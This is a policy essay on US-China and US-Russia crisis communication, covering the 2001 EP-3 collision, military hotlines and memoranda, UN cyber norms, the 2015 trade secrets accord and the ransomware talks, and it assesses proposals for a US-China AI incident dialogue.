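American reconnaissance planes regularly flew along the Chinese coast, and Chinese fighters regularly intercepted them. By early 2001 each government had complained to the other without result. Tang Jiaxuan, then China's foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that the flights had come closer and become more frequent since the second half of 2000, and that Washington ignored China's protests. Admiral Dennis Blair, who headed US Pacific Command, had the American defence attaché warn Beijing that Chinese pilots were flying dangerously close. Blair never learned whether the officials who received the warning passed it on. Both accounts appear in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026).

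On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan Island after its emergency calls went unanswered.

The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had flown intercepts. He told Georgetown University's podcast that he heard about the landing at around 9 a.m. and called the Chinese foreign ministry, but it was not taking calls. At about 9 p.m. the ministry summoned him and demanded an apology. According to a chronology by Mulvenon, an American officer first met the crew on 3 April, for 40 minutes. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Prueher signed a letter that used the word "sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

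It is less clear whether anyone in 2001 tried the direct line between the two presidents, which dates from 1998. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on it went unanswered that year, as they had after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But Digital Journal reported at the time that President George W. Bush and his aides had decided such a call would be premature. There is better evidence that Prueher's ordinary calls to the foreign ministry went unanswered for twelve hours.

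That silence seems to have come from confusion rather than protest. Several years later, at a seminar in Beijing, Blair learned that the navy, the army, the Communist Party and the provincial government on Hainan had sent the capital five different reports of the collision. Chinese participants confirmed that officials had not known what to do. A dedicated telephone would have helped little, because Chinese officials did not yet have a response to give. Prueher found it more useful to go through two men close to President Jiang Zemin, each of whom he had made a point of meeting for tea before the crisis.

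The maritime agreement played no visible part in the eleven days. The two sides held a special meeting under it in Guam that September and an annual meeting in Shanghai in April 2002. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) says the Shanghai meeting took place in a "professional and cooperative atmosphere". It was only the third annual meeting in more than four years.

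Chinese conduct improved for a while. Blair says Chinese pilots were immediately more disciplined when the American flights resumed after a couple of months. But he had also planned for American fighters to fly near the reconnaissance planes, and he thinks the pilots' conduct improved mainly because Beijing was alarmed by how much trouble one junior pilot could cause. By March 2009, Chinese vessels were harassing American surveillance ships, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*.

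### The telephone link and the memoranda of 2014

In November 2007 China agreed to a hotline between the two defence ministries, which Washington had wanted for years. The two sides signed an agreement on this Defense Telephone Link in 2008. In 2015 they added procedures for crises in an annex, published by the USC US-China Institute. A side that wants a call should normally give 48 hours' notice, but in a crisis it can ask for one without any. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, "positively or negatively", and can offer a different officer if the one requested is unavailable. The procedure is voluntary, so a government can refuse a call during a crisis without violating it.

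The memoranda began with a suggestion from Xi Jinping to President Barack Obama in June 2013. Erickson's *When Eagle Meets Dragon* describes eight weeks of negotiation, with five week-long meetings between working groups that included American naval officers. By then China had dropped its old objection. Both governments had accepted that they could not reconcile their views of maritime law, and neither wanted an accident to derail the relationship. Status also gave the result some appeal. Zhou (2015), then a fellow of the Chinese military's main research academy, calls the encounter rules the first confidence-building measure between the two militaries and thinks they put the weaker Chinese side on a more equal footing, in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*.

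Under the first memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), the two sides may brief each other on policy papers and invite each other to watch exercises. Despite its title, it does not require either side to announce a missile test or a large deployment. The United States wanted to add an annex on missile launches, but the two governments have never agreed on one. Neither side has to invite the other to an exercise, but a host that does so must send the invitation at least eight weeks ahead.

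The second memorandum covers encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft. The preamble to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) lists rules that both countries had already accepted, such as the international regulations for preventing collisions. A supplement, the department's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015), extended it to encounters between aircraft. According to The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015), pilots should follow the rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". A pilot whose mission is to drive off a surveillance plane could claim that exemption for almost anything. A clause against rude language and gestures, which the article treats with amusement, had a precedent. Before the collision, American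 crews had photographed Wang Wei making a rude sign from his cockpit.

| Arrangement | What each side undertakes | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime agreement, 1998 | To meet every year, and to say so in writing if it cannot | None for the written notice |
| Telephone link, 2008, with the 2015 annex | To answer a request for a call, yes or no | 24 hours, voluntary |
| Memorandum on activities, 2014 | To share policy papers and invite observers, if it wishes | Eight weeks for an invitation |
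| Memorandum on encounters, 2014, with the 2015 supplement | To follow safety rules where the mission allows | None needed |

### Counting unsafe intercepts

In October 2023 the US Defense Department reported that China had made more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300. American commanders reported that a Chinese fighter came within ten feet of a B-52 bomber at night that October.

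These are one government's figures, based on its own judgement of what is risky, and China rejects them. The department did not say how many flights it had made, so the risk per flight cannot be calculated. But American flights would have had to increase fivefold to account for the whole rise. The comparison is good enough to show that the encounter rules did not restrain Chinese pilots once Beijing wanted to increase the pressure. NDTV (2015) quoted Bonnie Glaser, an American specialist on China, warning that an aggressive operator could fail to apply the rules.

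China's cancellation of military talks in August 2022 did not start the rise in these intercepts, which had begun about a year earlier. In December 2024 the department reported fewer of them since the summit of November 2023, at which the two presidents agreed to restore the talks. The restored talks may not have caused the decline, because Chinese leaders controlled both the talks and the pilots, and may well have decided to resume the talks and restrain the pilots at the same time.

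*In Confidence*, published by AMTI, a maritime project at an American think tank, presents the 2014 memoranda as a way to keep the two militaries from misreading each other. But Chinese pilots knew what the American planes were doing and wanted them to stop, so misreading was not obviously the problem here.

### Pelosi's visit, the balloon and the way back

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August China cancelled a planned call between regional commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (a regular meeting of defence officials) and the meetings under the maritime agreement. It did not formally suspend the telephone link, but Elmgren and Koh think the other cancellations made it unusable in practice. The memorandum on activities and the annex on crisis calls both assign their yearly reviews to the Defense Policy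 Coordination Talks, so cancelling those talks also removed the forum where either side could have complained about the other cancellations.

The American and Soviet navies kept up their yearly review after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but China chose to withhold its own review with the United States. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, still met his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia in November 2022, so the break was not complete.

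An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, after it had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei, but China declined, according to the South China Morning Post. Tan Kefei, a spokesman for the Chinese defence ministry, said China had refused because the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere", The Washington Times (2023) reported. The refusal met the terms of the 2015 annex if it reached Washington in writing within 24 hours.

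No American defence secretary spoke to a Chinese defence minister by phone or video until 16 April 2024, more than 14 months after that request. By then China had replaced Wei and then his successor. Diplomats were still in contact. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had telephoned China's top foreign policy official, Wang Yi, the day before the shootdown, and the two met in Munich two weeks after it. Beijing had been unable to answer in 2001, but in 2023 it promptly refused the request and chose which of its officials would talk.

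Unofficial meetings helped to restore the military talks. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that American officials used Track Two meetings to test ideas about the rank of the participants and the subjects they might cover, then negotiated over those ideas through formal channels. President Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed to resume the talks. The two countries' most senior officers spoke that December, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks resumed in January 2024, and a working group under the maritime agreement met in April.

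Beran's account is plausible, though when she gave it she was about to become president of an organisation that runs Track Two meetings. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in similar meetings, says in the same KPBS report that they can prepare the ground but need support from both governments. Here, both presidents wanted a successful summit. China's dismissal of Li Shangfu, Wei's successor, in October 2023 also removed an obstacle, since Li was under American sanctions and had refused to meet Austin that June.

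### A safety device or a licence

Many American officials see a crisis line as a safety device that should be most reliable when relations are at their worst. After the balloon call failed, a Pentagon spokesman said that military lines were "particularly important in moments like this", according to The Washington Times (2023). On this view, a political dispute is not a good reason to refuse a call.

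Many Chinese strategists think the danger comes from American ships and planes operating near China, and that arrangements to make those operations safer also make them easier to continue. American officials recall Chinese officers comparing such rules to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. Li Shangfu told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away. If China's aim is to keep them away, some uncertainty about what happens after a collision is useful to it, and leaving American calls unanswered adds to that uncertainty.

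Both views have some merit. Blair's account partly supports the Chinese one, because he resumed the flights in 2001 partly so that China would not succeed in driving the United States away. But relying on uncertainty assumes that Beijing can control its own side of an encounter, which it could not do in 2001. Blair thought Chinese leaders also drew that lesson, since they dislike surprises.

China can also bargain with military contacts because the United States wants them. The Congressional Research Service records a series of Chinese suspensions, including ones after US arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010. Some critics told Congress that American eagerness for contact had given Beijing leverage. One option the service lists is to make fewer requests for contact and concentrate on the safety of American crews. The United States has also restricted contacts as a sanction.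 It broke them off after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and after the EP-3 collision Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld limited them to case-by-case approval.

### One round of nuclear talks

On 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit, officials from the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry met in Washington to discuss nuclear arms control for the first time in nearly five years. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, and Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese ministry's arms control department, led the delegations. The American side proposed steps to reduce risk, including notice of missile launches, and later complained that China never gave a substantive answer. On 17 July 2024 a Chinese spokesman announced that China was putting off another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

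The consultation lasted a little over eight months and produced one meeting, so it was a symbolic outcome by the definition used here. It is hard to say how much Taiwan had to do with its end. Arms sales may have been a convenient reason to stop talks that China did not much want. China's arsenal was much smaller than the American one and growing, so Beijing had little reason to discuss it. Peach (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, puts the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads, with 1,000 expected by 2030.

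In September 2024, while the consultation was suspended, China test-fired a long-range missile into the Pacific. It gave the United States some advance notice, which the Pentagon welcomed, and evidently did not need a standing dialogue to do so. Track Two talks also continued. At a meeting in July 2025, Chinese and American experts again suggested launch notices, and the American delegation briefed the State Department afterwards.

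### The maritime agreement as a model for AI

Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, want Washington and Beijing to copy the maritime agreement. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (2026), propose a standing body with a coordinating group and several subgroups, which would bring in technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists. The two governments would set it up in phases. It would have four functions:

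- to develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents
- to exchange information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules
- to set up procedures for notifying each other of an incident
- to consult after an incident and review what happened

They argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something from it. The maritime record supports the claim that such a dialogue can last. The agreement has outlasted the EP-3 crisis and the break of 2022, and officers were still meeting under it 28 years after it was signed. It is a reasonable precedent for the second function and perhaps the fourth, given the special meeting held five months after the EP-3 collision.

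The maritime talks are a poor precedent for notification because they have never obliged either side to report anything. The American-Soviet launch notices, with their fixed contents and 24-hour deadline, are a closer match. The maritime talks also offer little hope for shared definitions. The two militaries have discussed safe conduct since 1998 and still disagree about whether the American flights should take place. Governments could talk about AI for just as long without agreeing on whether a leaked model or a cyberattack counts as an accident.

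Elmgren and Koh's earlier proposal addresses some of these weaknesses. They would keep the channel voluntary, use it routinely so that staff stay in practice, and exclude attacks attributed to a government. They would also put civilian agencies in charge, because military bodies are especially exposed to political quarrels. For example, the State Department and the US government's AI testing centre could run the channel with China's foreign ministry and internet regulator.

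A civilian channel is worth trying, but civilians ran the nuclear consultation on both sides and China still stopped it over arms sales. Elmgren and Koh note that Sun Xiaobo, who led the Chinese delegation there, also coordinates AI affairs for his ministry. They accept that political shocks can disrupt any channel between the two countries. They think it matters more that both governments fear the same incidents, so that neither can use the channel as a bargaining chip. That condition was missing from the military channels, where Washington usually wanted to talk more than Beijing did.

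Excluding attacks by governments creates another problem, because in the first hours of a serious cyberattack officials may not know whether a government, a criminal group or a malfunctioning AI system is responsible. Beijing had five accounts of even a daylight collision between two aircraft. Officials who didn't yet know what had happened could still follow a rule that each side must acknowledge a message within an hour or two, if only to say that it is still finding out. None of the four military arrangements contains such a rule.

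## 1998–2026: cyber norms at the United Nations and between governments

Every year since 1998, the UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on information security at Russia's initiative. The talks that followed have produced eleven voluntary norms, a worldwide directory of officials to contact about cyber incidents and, in 2026, a permanent UN forum. The United States also made separate arrangements with Russia in 2013 and 2021, and with China in 2015. All of these efforts faced the difficulty of identifying an attacker, which hardly arose with missiles or warships. A satellite can show which country launched a missile, but the victim of a computer attack may need months to work out who was behind it, and the accused government can usually deny involvement.

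### The expert groups and the eleven norms

For most of this period the UN worked through Groups of Governmental Experts, panels of 15 to 25 states that met in private and could issue a report only if every member agreed. Six of these groups met from 2004 onward, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The first ended without a report. The third, which included the United States, Russia and China, agreed in 2013 that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information technology.

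Russia had wanted a new treaty for cyberspace, while the United States held that existing law was enough. After 2013, neither could easily maintain that a cyberattack fell outside the law. But the experts did not explain how the law applies. For example, the Charter lets a state defend itself against an "armed attack", but the experts did not say whether a blackout caused by malicious software counts as one. The finding does badly on the first of the four questions, because two governments could accept it and still disagree about how it applies to any actual operation.

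The next group, of 20 states, was more specific. In its report, the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) recommended eleven norms. Three of them ask for restraint. A state should not damage another's critical infrastructure (power grids, hospitals and water supplies, for example), attack the teams that respond to cyber emergencies, or knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful attacks. The other eight ask states to do the following:

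- cooperate to keep cyberspace stable
- exchange information about crime and terrorism
- answer requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack
- consider all the evidence before blaming anyone
- respect human rights online
- protect their own infrastructure
- keep their supply chains secure
- encourage people to report software flaws

Much of the rest of the report repeated the 2013 text. The main new rules, which the United States had pressed for, covered infrastructure, response teams and requests for help, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. All eleven rules are "voluntary, non-binding", as quoted in Savage's *2015 GGE Norms*. They became a political commitment of sorts on 23 December 2015, when the General Assembly called on every state to be guided by them.

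The experts also agreed that tracing an attack to a country is not enough to blame its government, and that accusations "should be substantiated", according to *GGE Recommendations International Law* (2019), a compilation by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. This is sensible, because attackers often work through computers in other countries. But it also lets an accused government reply that the charge is unproven, since intelligence agencies seldom want to publish how they identified an attacker.

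### From the breakdown of 2017 to a permanent forum

The fifth group, of 25 states, broke down in June 2017 over how international law applies to cyber operations, a question the third group had avoided. The American expert, Michele Markoff, wanted the report to explain how the rules on self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict apply. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would legitimise military responses and turn cyberspace into a battlefield, and Russia and China reportedly opposed the text too. A right of self-defence is most useful to a state that can identify its attacker and strike back, so a clear rule would have favoured the United States. The third group had been able to agree in 2013 partly because its finding was so general.

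In 2018 the General Assembly set up two bodies. Russia sponsored an open-ended working group, which any member state could join, and the United States sponsored a sixth expert group. Both issued consensus reports in 2021, although many diplomats had expected the rivalry to paralyse them. In *Mutual Warning*, the Russian analyst Shakirov credits this largely to an understanding between Russian and American diplomats. Through the working group's report, the whole UN membership endorsed the norms. The expert group added guidance on how to apply each norm and acknowledged that humanitarian law covers cyber operations in an armed conflict, which the previous expert group had failed to agree on.

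A second working group met from 2021 to July 2025. It continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and agreed on an interim report that July. Its most practical product was the directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. Each participating state names a diplomat and a technical expert whom other states can contact about an incident, and the UN Secretariat regularly sends them test messages. More than 100 states have joined. As with the 1963 hotline, no state is required to use the directory. A state does not have to report an incident, and it has no deadline for replying when another state asks about one.

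The permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, replaced the working group in 2026. It holds a plenary session every year and a review conference every five years, and has two smaller thematic groups (Digital Watch, *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*). At the organisational session in March, Iran and Russia asked for changes to the agenda, and the session ended without adopting one (Digital Watch, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*). Global Partners Digital (2026), a British advocacy group, warned that the forum could stall if members interpret its consensus rule as requiring unanimity.

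The main positions had moved little by the first working session, from 20 to 24 July. Russia again called for legally binding agreements and also asked for improvements to the directory, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information security association. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that the European Union wanted states to carry out the existing confidence-building measures first. The thematic groups will first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

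The UN talks have therefore survived the breakdown of 2017 and a major war. But the fourth question applies to the norms as well as the meetings. In 2020 Australia, Mexico, Indonesia and other states proposed that governments voluntarily survey how they were carrying out the norms (DFAT, *Joint OEWG proposal survey of national implementation*, 2020). A government can use such a survey to show that it protects its own power grid, but it would not use it to report that it had attacked another country's.

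### Attacks on infrastructure since 2015

On 23 December 2015, the day of the General Assembly's resolution, hackers cut power to parts of western Ukraine. It was the first blackout known to result from a cyberattack. The table lists it with some of the best-documented later operations. The accused governments deny responsibility for all of them.

| Date | Target | Government blamed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
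| December 2015 | Regional power companies in Ukraine | Russia | About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours |
| December 2016 | A transmission station near Kyiv | Russia | Part of the city lost power for about an hour |
| June 2017 | Ukrainian businesses and agencies (the NotPetya software, which then spread abroad) | Russia | About $10 billion in damage worldwide, by a White House estimate |
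| February 2022 | The Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's forces used | Russia | Tens of thousands of modems failed across Europe, and operators lost remote contact with 5,800 German wind turbines |
| 2023–2024 | Power, water and transport networks in the United States (the Volt Typhoon intrusions) | China | Long-term access, with no known damage |

The evidence attributing the Ukrainian attacks to Russia is fairly strong. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the two blackouts and NotPetya, and detailed what each was alleged to have done. Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine began before the norm. The National Security Archive's *Ukraine cyber chronology as of November 20 2022* (2022) lists a 2014 attack on the country's election commission, which a security company later attributed to a group with suspected links to Russian intelligence.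 The attacks became more destructive after 2015, when a working norm would have made them less so.

Russia could still argue that it did not break the norm, which prohibits only damage that is "contrary to its obligations under international law". In wartime, a military communications network can be a lawful target. That argument might cover Viasat, but it is much weaker for NotPetya, which wrecked the computers of shipping companies and hospitals that had nothing to do with the conflict. American agencies concluded that China was using the Volt Typhoon intrusions to prepare to disrupt these networks in a crisis, but the norm covers only damage, so a state can prepare for years without breaking it.

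The United States has tested the same limits. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed malicious code in Russia's power grid. In January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, President Trump said that the city's lights had largely gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have".

Fear of retaliation explains the record of cyberattacks on power grids better than the norm does. As far as is publicly known, the United States, Russia and China have never caused a blackout in one another's territory by cyberattack, even during the war in Ukraine. This is one fact in the norm's favour, but each of the three could retaliate. Ukraine was less able to, and it did suffer such blackouts. If the norm were holding states back, it should have protected Ukraine as much as the United States.

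The infrastructure norm describes recognisable conduct, so it does better on the first question than the 2013 finding, although the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. Because it is a prohibition, it doesn't need to require action by a set time. The norm fails on the third and fourth questions because it didn't visibly restrain the state with the strongest reason to break it, and it did not hold when relations broke down. Governments cite the norms when they publicly blame an attacker, which has diplomatic value but has not so far stopped the attacks.

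### The cyber line of 2013 and its use in 2016

The American-Russian measures of June 2013 were more practical. After two years of talks, Presidents Obama and Putin announced three links, which the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would regularly exchange technical information about malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
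- Each government could use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to ask about a cyber incident.
- A secure voice line would connect the American cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

The measures were meant to stop a misunderstood incident from growing into a crisis. They did not require either government to ask a question or to answer one by a set time. A joint working group first met in Washington that November. The following spring, after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States suspended the presidential commission that the group was part of. The links between the risk reduction centres stayed open.

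Nobody used the cyber channel until the autumn of 2016. By then, Russian military intelligence had stolen emails from the Democratic Party and passed them to outlets that published them, and hackers had been probing state voting systems. *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, describes the American response. CIA director John Brennan warned the head of Russia's security service by telephone on 4 August. Obama warned Putin in person in China in early September, with only interpreters present. On 7 October, Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written message threatening serious economic consequences.

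The United States sent Moscow a message over the cyber channel on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election. It went between the two countries' risk reduction centres as text with attachments, not over the voice line. According to a senior official quoted by NBC Philadelphia, the message said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace. UN experts had agreed in 2013 that international law applies there, but in 2017 they failed to agree that the law of armed conflict does too.

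Rice told the committee she did not regard using the line as an escalation. Russian officials had often objected that Washington was not raising its complaints through the standard channels, and the message met that objection. In her view, Obama had already delivered the real warning in September. The two sides eventually exchanged eight messages, four each, but only three had any substance. The United States sent technical details of the hacking. Russia denied any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

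Some American officials thought the warnings had worked. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress that the activity against voting systems "seemed to have curtailed", CyberScoop reported. Rice said that officials had seen no sign of further hacking before the vote. But investigators later found that Russian officers had examined county election websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida in October, and had sent more than 100 emails containing malicious software to Florida election officials days before the election. The timing suggests the emails came after the 31 October message. Avril Haines, Rice's deputy, thought Obama's September warning had deterred Russia from altering the vote. This is possible, but nobody has shown that Russia planned to do so. The committee concluded only that the warnings "may or may not" have moderated Russia's conduct.

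The message arrived and got an answer, as the channel's designers intended. But they had designed the channel for misunderstandings, where a government does not know about an attack from its territory and can investigate when another government asks. If the government ordered the attack, it learns mainly how much the other side has found out. The 2013 measures therefore do badly on the third question, but reasonably well on the fourth, because the link survived the Crimean crisis.

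### The trade secrets accord of 2015

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced years of such thefts to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. China called the accusations unfounded, and that summer Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying made it harder for Washington to press China about the thefts.

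The United States then turned to criminal charges and the threat of sanctions. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese officers, the first time it had criminally charged foreign government employees with commercial hacking. China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in response. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers and on those who profit from them. In September, days before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, newspapers were reporting that sanctions on Chinese companies were ready. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, ahead of him to negotiate, and the two presidents announced an accord on 25 September.

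Both governments published the accord, which limited later arguments about the text. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the intent of giving its companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The accord is a political commitment and does not restrict ordinary espionage. It would have allowed the theft of more than 20 million people's records from the US personnel office, which the United States had disclosed that summer and officials privately blamed on China.

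Under the accord, the two sides also promised timely answers to requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and updates on the resulting investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year, beginning before the end of 2015, to review how quickly and how well each side had answered. A hotline would handle requests that ran into difficulty. The accord set no deadline in hours for a "timely" answer, but the meetings gave each side a regular occasion to complain, as meetings under the 1972 agreement had for the American and Soviet navies.

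The commitment required much more of China than of the United States, which spied on foreign companies but denied passing the results to its own companies. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the agreement was deep only for China. China's main benefit was that the United States did not impose the sanctions.

### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on compliance came from FireEye, the American security company that had bought Mandiant. *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined activity from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye believed worked from China or for Chinese state interests. The data came from the company's breach investigations, the client networks it monitored and its detection products. FireEye counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network. It found 262 compromises, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

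FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that the number of compromises active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. The 262 compromises over 40 months average between six and seven new ones a month, so the April 2014 figure must include many intrusions that had begun earlier. The count therefore falls when companies find and remove intruders, as well as when hackers stay away.

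The figures for the last months are also the least reliable, because FireEye counted only what it had found by June 2016 and victims often discover a breach long after it begins. The company's own median delay for 2015 was 146 days. The blog emptywheel pointed out at the time that the recent numbers might rise as more victims called FireEye in, and that the company did not show which kinds of targets accounted for the decline. Late discovery could exaggerate the fall in 2016, but it cannot explain much of the fall in 2014, since victims had had two years to find those intrusions.

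FireEye had no commercial reason to report a decline in Chinese hacking. Two months after doing so, it cut jobs and lowered its yearly revenue forecast from at least $780 million to between $716 million and $728 million, partly because smaller breaches meant less work, according to the International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

### Why the intrusions fell

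The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. This is the baseline problem again, and the earlier trend accounts for much of the accord's apparent effect. FireEye saw a further drop in the run-up to Xi's visit and suggested that Beijing may have wanted to avoid embarrassment during it. We would expect low numbers afterwards whether the accord worked or the existing trend continued.

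American pressure fits the timing better. The indictments came in May 2014, just before the decline, and the sanctions threat came just before the further drop of 2015. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, listed the threat among several causes, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. The accord complemented this pressure by setting out what Beijing had to stop doing to avoid the sanctions, which the threat alone would not have made clear.

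Xi's changes at home might have reduced the hacking anyway. He took personal charge of internet security policy in February 2014, and his campaign against corruption made it risky for officers to use state equipment to steal secrets for private buyers. At the end of 2015 he moved the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. That was too late to have started the decline, although preparations for the move may have disrupted the units earlier. The reorganisation was also meant to tighten control over hacking for the state's benefit, which could have reduced theft but would not necessarily have done so.

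The third possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. FireEye called the remaining threat "less voluminous but more focused". But for better concealment to explain the whole fall, dozens of groups would have had to change their methods at about the same time, and FireEye found no such coordinated shift. One group used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another replaced its tools only after a public report exposed them.

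But concealment probably explains part of the fall. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two members of a group known as APT10, which they said worked with China's Ministry of State Security. From about 2014 the group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach their clients. One such break-in can expose dozens of firms, most of which would have no reason to suspect it.

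Commercial hacking by Chinese groups very likely fell between 2014 and 2016, probably more because of American pressure and Xi's reforms than because of the accord. The accord may have kept such hacking down for a year or two. In June 2016, when the hacking was at its low point, a senior American official said the government was still assessing whether China was complying.

The intent clause made that assessment difficult. FireEye described a group that collected data about navigation software at an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016, apparently to steal it. Navigation technology has both military and commercial uses. The accord would permit stealing the data for the air force but not for a manufacturer, and an outsider usually cannot see who receives the files.

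American officials later became more definite in accusing China of breaking the agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, and the US Trade Representative reached a similar finding that month. When the Justice Department announced the APT10 charges in December, it accused China of violating its commitment. China rejected these accusations. The ministerial dialogue had met three times by the end of 2016. The Trump administration replaced it with a new one, which met once, in October 2017. A trade war began the next year.

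On the first question, the accord does well on paper but less well in practice, because intent is so hard to observe. It had regular duties, but without deadlines. On the third question, it probably deserves a small share of the credit for a real change in conduct, and on the fourth it failed. Downs and colleagues argue that a demanding agreement needs a heavy penalty. The threat of one was credible in September 2015, when the sanctions were ready. By 2018 Washington was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods for many reasons, so Beijing could no longer expect to avoid penalties just by restraining its hacking.

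### The ransomware talks of 2021–2022

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021 criminals used it against Colonial Pipeline, whose shutdown caused fuel shortages along the American east coast. US officials said the attackers were probably in Russia but did not accuse the Russian government. President Biden met Putin in Geneva on 16 June and asked him to act against ransomware gangs. Biden also gave Putin a list of 16 sectors that should be off limits to attack, according to the PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*. The list included energy, which the UN norm already covered.

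The two presidents set up a group of experts under Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, and Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council. It had met online four times by mid-July. According to Shakirov, the two sides disagreed about its purpose, with the Americans wanting arrests and the Russians wanting a wider discussion that would include protecting military command systems. In September 2020 Putin had proposed an agreement on cyber incidents modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. That model was a poor fit because a naval captain can see which ship has come too close, but the victim of a hack cannot see who the attacker is.

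American intelligence agencies had to decide which facts about suspects they could safely give Russia, and Russian investigators complained that they received too little to build a case. In September an FBI official said he saw no indication that Russia had cracked down.

On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service said it had raided the homes of 14 members of REvil, a gang that had attacked the meat company JBS and the software firm Kaseya. The service seized nearly $7 million and 20 luxury cars and said it had acted at the request of the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Praises Russia's Arrest of Ransomware Gang Members* (2022). A senior American official credited the experts' group, through which Washington had passed on information about individuals, and said one of the men was responsible for the Colonial attack (White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior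 Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022)).

Russia had more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine at the time, and hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites on the day of the arrests. Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022) reported that some observers thought Moscow could have acted months earlier but had waited until good news would distract attention. The American official said the arrests had nothing to do with Ukraine, but added that he or she could not speak for the Kremlin's motives.

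Both readings can be true. Moscow may have picked the date for political effect, but it still needed names, and it had received some through the channel. Russia had rarely arrested hackers for attacks on foreign companies, so the arrests were a clear departure from its usual conduct. The talks produced a more visible result in seven months than the UN norms had in six years. Under one of those norms, states should not let attackers use their territory. Russia acted on it only when Washington asked about particular people and both presidents wanted a result from their summit.

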